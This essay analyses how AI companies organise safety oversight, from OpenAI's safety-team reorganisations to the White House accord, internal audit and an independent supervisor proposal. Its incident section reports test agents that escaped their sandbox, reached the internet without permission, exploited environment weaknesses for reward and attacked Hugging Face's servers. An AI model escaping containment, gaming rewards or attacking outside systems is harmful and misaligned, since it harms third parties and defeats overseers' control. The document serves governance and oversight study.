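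In a hypothetical AI company, one engineer trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and a colleague tests whether it does. The engineer's work belongs in the first line, because the refusals are part of the product, while the tester's belongs in the second. If the company puts both on one safety team, it either separates the engineer from the training she has to influence or leaves the tester working for the people whose model he tests.

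Hazards can also appear long before a launch. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do damage outside the company while staff are still testing it. A head of safety who approves releases but not tests would have no say over that danger.

Production pressure is strong. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Its rival Anthropic had gone from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. OpenAI was also preparing a public share sale that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A company that releases a model late loses customers and worries its investors, so its chief executive feels the pressure as much as any launch manager.

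### OpenAI's changes since 2024

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's task was to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, according to the newsletter Obsolete. AI researchers need computing power to do their work, so the promise amounted to a budget. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

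OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, which gave safety staff a possible way to bypass the chief executive. But Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the staff working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety had left. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic that month. OpenAI then disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety, left in November.

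OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a successor to its Superalignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. Teams that last less than a year and a half have little chance to gain the experience of a long-serving director of Naval Reactors, regardless of where they sit in the organisation.

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly gave up direct oversight of safety. Employees told New York Times reporters that he was not closely involved in security, which includes keeping test models inside their test environments (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). They said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

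It is unclear how much safety staff lost in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman telling the New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. A direct line to the CEO is worth less when the CEO thinks that way. Even so, the CEO then has to hear bad news regularly, and the head of safety can later show that the CEO heard it.

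In July, Heidecke left, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

If Glaese reports to Mark Chen, as her title suggests, a tester's concern has to go through Jain, Glaese and Mark Chen before it reaches Altman. If each of them passed on 80% of serious concerns, the rate invented for the battery company's managers, about half would reach him. Glaese and Mark Chen are also responsible for producing new models.

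### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain that risk. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this the next day.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the preparedness team's work, divided by subject. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, and that all of them reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. Both have specialists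 working on separate risks, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain does, and the risk is the one Vaughan described at NASA, where each group had part of the information. A model might look acceptable to the cybersecurity specialists and to the biologists separately, yet have a general skill at evading controls that makes both kinds of misuse easier. Noticing that would fall to Jain or to whoever reads all the results for her.

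OpenAI's statement also did not mention the head of preparedness. Engadget's Chen had noted in July that the company still had an executive with that title, hired earlier in the year to prepare for severe risks. The statement does not make clear whether that person runs the specialists, advises Jain or does something else.

### The argument for putting safety inside research

Mark Chen said he wanted the July change to integrate safety work with the development of new models and give it an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

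There is good reason to involve safety specialists during training, because training forms most of a model's behaviour. A tester who first sees the model a month before launch can ask for a filter or a delay, but cannot easily change the habits it has learned. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their intended tools did not work. Some earned rewards for it, which can strengthen the habit. A safety specialist watching the run could have questioned those rewards as it happened, instead of seeing only the bad habit and a good score in a summary at the end.

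However, the people running that training worked in research, and working closely with it did not prevent the problem, perhaps because faults are easy to overlook while scores are improving.

Critics of the July change reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Mark Chen's argument about where safety staff work does not really answer this concern about who they report to. Under the arrangement Hopkins favours, OpenAI's safety researchers could join every training meeting and still have a boss outside research who sets their pay and hears their objections.

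A better argument for a shared boss is that much alignment work belongs in the first line. A company would gain little by having a separate department train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Glaese can also move researchers onto a safety problem without negotiating with another division. But neither advantage requires the capability testers to report to her. A company could leave alignment with research and put someone else in charge of the testers and of deciding whether their results are good enough. The testers would then depend on researchers' goodwill to learn what is new in each model, and they could end up with the "empty gun" that Woods described.

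### Two calls for more distance

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue for separating safety from operations. They take the idea of normalised deviance from Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster and also examine the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They find four causes of drift in these cases: production pressure, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They think all four are at work in AI companies at once.

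One recommendation is that safety organisations report through structures insulated from deployment timelines. These organisations should be able to delay or halt a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship it. Staff would put their objections in writing, managers would have to answer in writing, and disputes would go up through a separate channel. The company would also report safety findings to outsiders.

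Applied strictly, the rule about who may overrule a safety objection excludes the chief executive, because Altman and his counterparts at other AI companies are under as much pressure to ship as anyone who works for them. The board or someone outside the company would have to make the final decision. Barkett and colleagues do not explain how a board would do so in time.

They also chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. Their evidence that AI companies are drifting comes largely from published criticism and the public departures of safety researchers. They also hold that organisations drift while following their rules, which limits what a new reporting line can do, since a separate safety department could drift too.

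One argument about outside oversight also supports integrating safety teams into model development. People learn to judge advanced models by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies and outside overseers tend to lack it. An independent safety department would have a milder version of this problem if its staff stopped working on models themselves.

Before leaving OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's safety culture broken. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his complaint that, as OpenAI "springs from one launch to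 the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary.

Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power and aviation, with layers of safeguards and slow planning, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He accuses OpenAI of fixing problems only after they appear. That criticism would also apply to a company with a separate safety department if the department worked at the same speed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of approach, but thought this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. He had more standing than most safety staff because he wrote OpenAI's main safety policy, but he still did not expect to slow the company down.

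### What happened to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks to measure their abilities and had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied private code.

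People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table combines OpenAI's own account with what reporters and outside researchers found.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Months before the attack** | Two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. | Executives told them that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. |
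| **13 May** | Agents probed Hugging Face's site for weaknesses. | Staff missed it. |
| **26 May** | Agents had reached the open internet, which they were not allowed to do. | An internal team noticed, but the testing went on. |
| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. |
| **21 July** | OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. | OpenAI paused some model work and delayed a release. |

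The two emails are the clearest case of production pressure. Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages, although the workers who described the executives' reply did so anonymously. A direct line would have added little, because the warning had already reached top executives without any middle manager softening it. The employees could not delay the tests, and everyone they could appeal to cared about the release date. Requiring executives to answer safety objections in writing, with a copy to the board's committee, would at least have made it harder for them to refuse.

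The warning signs in May and June did not get past the lower levels of the organization. Sabin does not suggest that anyone pressed the on-call staff to keep the test running. They were responsible for a test in which agents were meant to hack things, so strange activity may have looked like the test working. NASA engineers had come to see damaged O-rings in much the same way.

A list of events that require a stop would have helped more than a general power to stop work, because nobody would have had to judge how serious each event was. If "any agent reaches the internet without permission" had been on the list, the team that noticed it in late May, eight weeks before OpenAI told the public about the attack, would have had to halt the tests and call a senior person. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher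 who discovered the probing of 13 May, saying that catching it then could have prevented the larger attack.

Stopping a test also costs much less than stopping a launch. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a two-day pause costs $1 million and an attack on another company costs $500 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. The pause is worth its cost if it removes a risk of more than 0.2%. On-call staff who face complaints about every needless pause, and would share the blame for an attack with many others, will wait for a much higher risk before pausing.

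The speed of the attack limited what a direct line to the chief executive could have done once it began. Even if the head of safety could have reached Altman within hours, much of the 13 hours would have passed before he made a decision, and a board committee could not have met in time. In May, by contrast, there were weeks to spare. The safety function therefore needed to give the people watching the tests the power to stop work, and to keep the direct line for disputes about whether to restart.

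The reporting lines may also have kept the people in charge of safety and security from sharing information. Test agents that escape are a problem for both, and by March the two apparently no longer met under Altman's close supervision. Goglia argues that airline departments exchange information properly only at the very top, and this would apply here if Altman had stepped back. But nobody has published an account of who told whom in May, so this is a guess about the cause.

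OpenAI wrote in August that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", though it had many other odd events to sort through. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, citing 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. A spokesperson responded that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found.

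The missed signals came before the July reorganisation, so it cannot have caused them. The company also cannot have reorganised because of what it learned from them if most of its leaders did not yet know how much they had missed.

### Who can dismiss the checkers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

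Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He received nothing in writing. He believed the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust". It denied that raising safety concerns played any part in the decision, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

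Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, and a company must be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle its secrets. But the dispute shows a drawback of letting the company's managers decide such cases alone. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. That fear could reduce the number of warnings even if every dismissal was justified, because the remaining staff cannot see the evidence.

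The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups only after losing their jobs. If the committee had been required to approve the dismissal of anyone working with outside investigators, it would have heard both sides first. Such a requirement would also protect the company, which could show that people other than the researchers' bosses had approved the decision.

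### Outside assessors inside the company

OpenAI has since let outsiders do some of the checking on its premises. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin work. The company linked the plan to its commitments under a White House accord on AI.

The groups have different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles embedded support more than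 an independent check.

These assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models, and no OpenAI manager writes their appraisals, a combination that an internal department finds hard to achieve. Their weakness is that OpenAI decides what they see, based on what it judges each evaluation to need. Altman had spoken of giving outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

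The assessors also publish findings rather than approve releases. They could have told the public in June that the monitoring was weak, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the test.

### Anthropic's officer and the other companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that more capable models require, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had met the policy's requirements. This goes further than a direct line to the chief executive, which would only let the officer advise on the decision. Staff could also report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously.

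The officer was not independent of operations, though. That month Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan could understand a model's risks better than almost any outsider, and his standing in the company would make him hard to ignore. But he would also be judging the results of research he helped lead.

Most of Anthropic's competitors have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies' policies, including those of OpenAI,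 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, described no such role, so the median score was 0%.

Companies did better on other kinds of oversight, but not consistently. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for having a board risk committee, while seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit. On paper, OpenAI had a strong route to the board but, unlike Anthropic, no senior executive whose job was to use it.

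The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what the companies do. A company could have an effective head of safety whom its policy never mentions. OpenAI had a head of safety systems but got no credit for a risk officer. The scoring also involves judgement, and it predates OpenAI's 2026 changes.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34% against a median of 18%, but in 2026 it too disclosed that its models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, as did Google and Meta. An AI company can therefore have the post and still lose control of a test. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's officer made no difference, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without him.

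The companies could improve fastest on governance. A company that copied the best practice found among the 12 on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis, where nobody yet has good methods, would bring it only to 39%. Appointing a risk officer takes a board decision and a salary, and banks and airlines have done it for years.

Companies have a reason to keep their policies vague, however. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so each specific promise is another one it could be fined for breaking. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the policies who would make the final decision or who could veto it.

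## What governments and researchers now ask of AI companies

AI companies' own safety policies mostly left it unclear who checks a model and who can hold it back. In autumn 2026 the US government asked for a more definite structure. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

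The accord is voluntary and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, creates no new regulatory requirements. The magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text, quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

### The four layers of the White House accord

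The table pairs each layer with the closest role in the three lines model, in which one group manages the risk, a second monitors and challenges the first, and auditors check both.

| Layer | What each company promised | Nearest role in the three lines model | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | To monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | First line | How strict the controls must be |
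| **Internal team** | To have staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Second or third line | Whom the team answers to, and whether it may stop a release |
| **Outside auditor** | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Outside the three lines | Who counts as independent, and who pays |
| **Board committee** | To have independent directors hear from all the others | Governing body | What the directors must do about a serious problem |

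The internal controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also prevent models from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Engineers who train models would normally run such controls. But this layer also includes monitoring a model's capabilities, although testing for dangerous capabilities is second-line work in the three lines model. A company could therefore keep this promise while leaving its capability testers in the research division.

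The internal team comes closest to an independent safety department, but it is unclear what kind of department it is. The accord later mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is an internal audit department. Such a department would answer to the board and stay out of the work it checks. But this team must also make sure the company fixes problems, which sounds more like the job of a second-line safety department that answers to management.

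A company could comply with the accord by making the team internal audit, without having a safety department independent of research. If the team is a safety department instead, the company may have nobody on staff who checks that department. The accord also does not specify whom the team reports to, so a company could have it report to the head of research.

The accord also doesn't guarantee the team the power to stop a release. The companies promised to "empower" it, which could mean a right to halt a launch or only a budget and a right to ask questions. In the weaker case, if the team found just before a launch that a control had failed, it would have to persuade someone else to hold the model back.

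The board committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, so directors can compare accounts. If the engineers report that their monitoring works but the auditor reports that it missed a month of network traffic, the directors know what to ask about. These reports give safety staff a possible route past the chief executive, provided managers don't edit them first. None of the four layers includes a direct line to the chief executive.

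### The deadlines and what happens if a company misses them

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed each company will, by 31 December 2026, form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

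Each company has to hire an auditor a month before its standards are due, so the company and auditor may agree on the scope of an audit before there is a standard to audit against. The companies also write the standards themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee that met on 31 January might have no findings to discuss, and could then review only whether the company had formed a team and signed a contract.

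The accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public promises. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would be easier to enforce this way than a promise to "empower" a team.

A company could make the promises more binding by writing them into its own safety framework, but it would then risk fines from California for breaking them. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

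### Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

The companies agreed to hire the auditors, so each will presumably choose and pay its own. National Law Review notes that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or test methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. A company can also pick auditors who understand its technology, and a government list might not include them.

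*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes how a company could get a favourable report without anyone lying. It could agree with the auditor on a scope that leaves out the main risks, or hire the firm that helped design the controls. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to explain what they did not examine. Stricter standards might bring her business, but auditors in finance and cybersecurity already work under similar rules.

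Payment can influence even an honest auditor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract is worth $5 million a year, and the auditor has a 90% chance of keeping it after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report costs the auditor an average of $1.5 million the following year. If a shared fund paid for the audit and someone other than the company assigned the work, the harsh report would cost the auditor nothing.

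### The European code's commitment 8

The European Union had already asked companies to decide who is responsible for AI risks. Commitment 8 in the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is titled "Systemic risk responsibility allocation". Many developers of the most capable models have signed the code.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must "define, allocate, and document responsibility" for assessing how it identifies, ranks, reduces, monitors and controls systemic risks, which range from criminal misuse to wide social and economic harm. The company reports the results to its management body or an equivalent, such as the board, which is responsible for oversight.

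Like the accord, commitment 8 sends findings to the top of the company. It also requires companies to document who is responsible for what, which shows who should have caught a problem. When OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in May 2026, for example, such a document could have shown whose job it was to decide whether the test should continue. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets each company choose who carries out the assessments and how to organise them.

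### Internal auditors who answer to the board

Schuett would fill that gap with an internal audit department that reports to the board. He argues that it could find risk practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain undue influence over the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

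Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI companies.

Gomez and colleagues describe how such a department could operate, starting with what it should examine. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do. A system-level audit covers the model's surroundings, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and what information they have.

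Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but a company can pass one with arrangements that fail in practice. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, yet it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and their findings go out of date quickly.

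Each kind of audit might have found a different problem at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A model audit could have detected the agents' tendency to exploit weaknesses, a system audit could have found the gaps in monitoring, and a governance audit could have examined why executives put the release date ahead of two employees' warnings.

Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with a chief audit executive on the company's payroll who brings in outside specialists. Auditors on staff know how the company works, but outsiders may think the company is just checking itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more confidential information with it, and the firm may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. The mixed arrangement needs clear rules about who is responsible for each finding,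 or nobody will follow up on it.

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. But Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between two annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a baseline, extra audits after serious incidents, and automated checks where possible, though someone also needs to review the automated checks.

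A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered one on 26 May, when staff noticed that agents had reached the internet, the auditors would have finished between 7 July and 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. An audit can check in advance whether staff know when to halt a test, but someone still has to decide to halt it.

Auditors also need access to sensitive material. They need interviews and incident records to see whether a company follows its controls, because policies and organisation charts show only whether those controls are well designed. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and system logs are the most dangerous to share, because a thief who obtained the weights could use the model without the company's safeguards.

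Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time-limited sessions for this material. Apollo Research once studied the written reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on how much it could see and for how long. If a company refuses such access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say that they can offer only limited assurance. They leave open how auditors should divide the work with safety teams, outside evaluators and the board.

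### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. OpenAI's pilot in November gave evaluators less access than that.

An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal discussions and watch training runs as they happen. Such an evaluator might have seen the emails in which OpenAI's employees complained about poor monitoring.

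Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages that the plan's evaluators lack, even with a desk at the company and the right to publish. The state or a levy funds the supervisors, so a bank cannot stop their pay. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. They can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

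Banking also shows that having powers isn't enough. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### A supervisor whom the company cannot dismiss

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to accept a supervisor as well as evaluators. The supervisor would be an independent team inside each company, with an employee's access and the authority to halt certain work. The companies would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss that person.

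This power would cover a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed test environment

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for including the last item. But nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out, so a supervisor who could only refuse permission would have had no request to refuse in May. To prevent the attack, the supervisor would have needed the power to halt a test already under way and keep it stopped until staff understood what had happened.

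Rosenbacke and colleagues list other weaknesses in their proposal. No law provides for such a supervisor, so they would start with a contract, which binds only the companies that sign it. A company facing a stop that threatens years of work could withdraw or move the work to another country. They therefore want a law eventually. Companies that signed early could also fall behind rivals, so the stops would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had joined.

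The supervisor would still depend on the company for information, and many people with the right skills have worked for an AI company or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the company's influence with fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor could take a job there, but they do not expect to remove it.

They describe their independent body as five to seven people who read companies' answers about who holds power, and who do not regulate companies or evaluate models. But the same body would hear the supervisor's final appeals and decide whether to extend emergency stops. Only one seat is reserved for an AI safety researcher, so the body would struggle to settle a technical dispute about a model within days unless it had its own expert staff.

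The proposal has not been tested in a trial. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older safeguards, from football referees to the levers that stop a train when the driver lets go, and found that most began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. They present these as illustrations, not as evidence that the safeguards would work in AI. Three of the researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

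### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Independence | Information | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The accord's internal team** | The company employs it, and the accord does not name its boss. | The accord sets no rule on access. | The accord does not grant one. |
| **The accord's outside auditor** | The company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. | The contract decides. | None |
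| **Internal audit** | The company employs the auditors, but they answer to the board. | Full access in principle, with limits on the most sensitive technical material | None |
| **Evaluators with employee-level access** | They work for an outside group, but the company grants their access. | As much as an employee, if the company keeps its promise | None, but they can publish |
| **Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor** | A shared fund pays the team, and the company cannot dismiss the person who can stop work. | As much as an employee | Can halt the actions on a published list |

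Only the supervisor would have the power to stop work, and no company has accepted one. The other proposals depend on the chief executive or the board to act on what the checkers find. That may be enough when engineers have months to repair a weak control, but not during an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

The proposals also overlap less than they seem to. Internal auditors could check whether the safety department does its job, and outside evaluators could check the models. Neither group would do the daily work of finding hazards, so a company that hired both but neglected its safety department would have little safety work for them to review.

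Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to start with steps that require no contract or law. A company could publish who can stop training or a release, who can override that person, and who must be told about the override. It could also test the power to stop in a drill, with an outsider watching. A drill at OpenAI in April might have shown whether on-call staff would halt an experiment when an agent reached the internet.

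They would also have the company count the decisions that changed after someone objected. This count is more informative than the number of stops, because many stops could result from either alert supervisors or careless engineers.

Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company releases a model every 110 days and its only independent team needs 150 days to review each one. The team would start on the fourth model 120 days after its release, when the fifth was already in use. A second team would clear the backlog. Otherwise, the company would have to slow its releases or sell models before an independent team had finished checking them.
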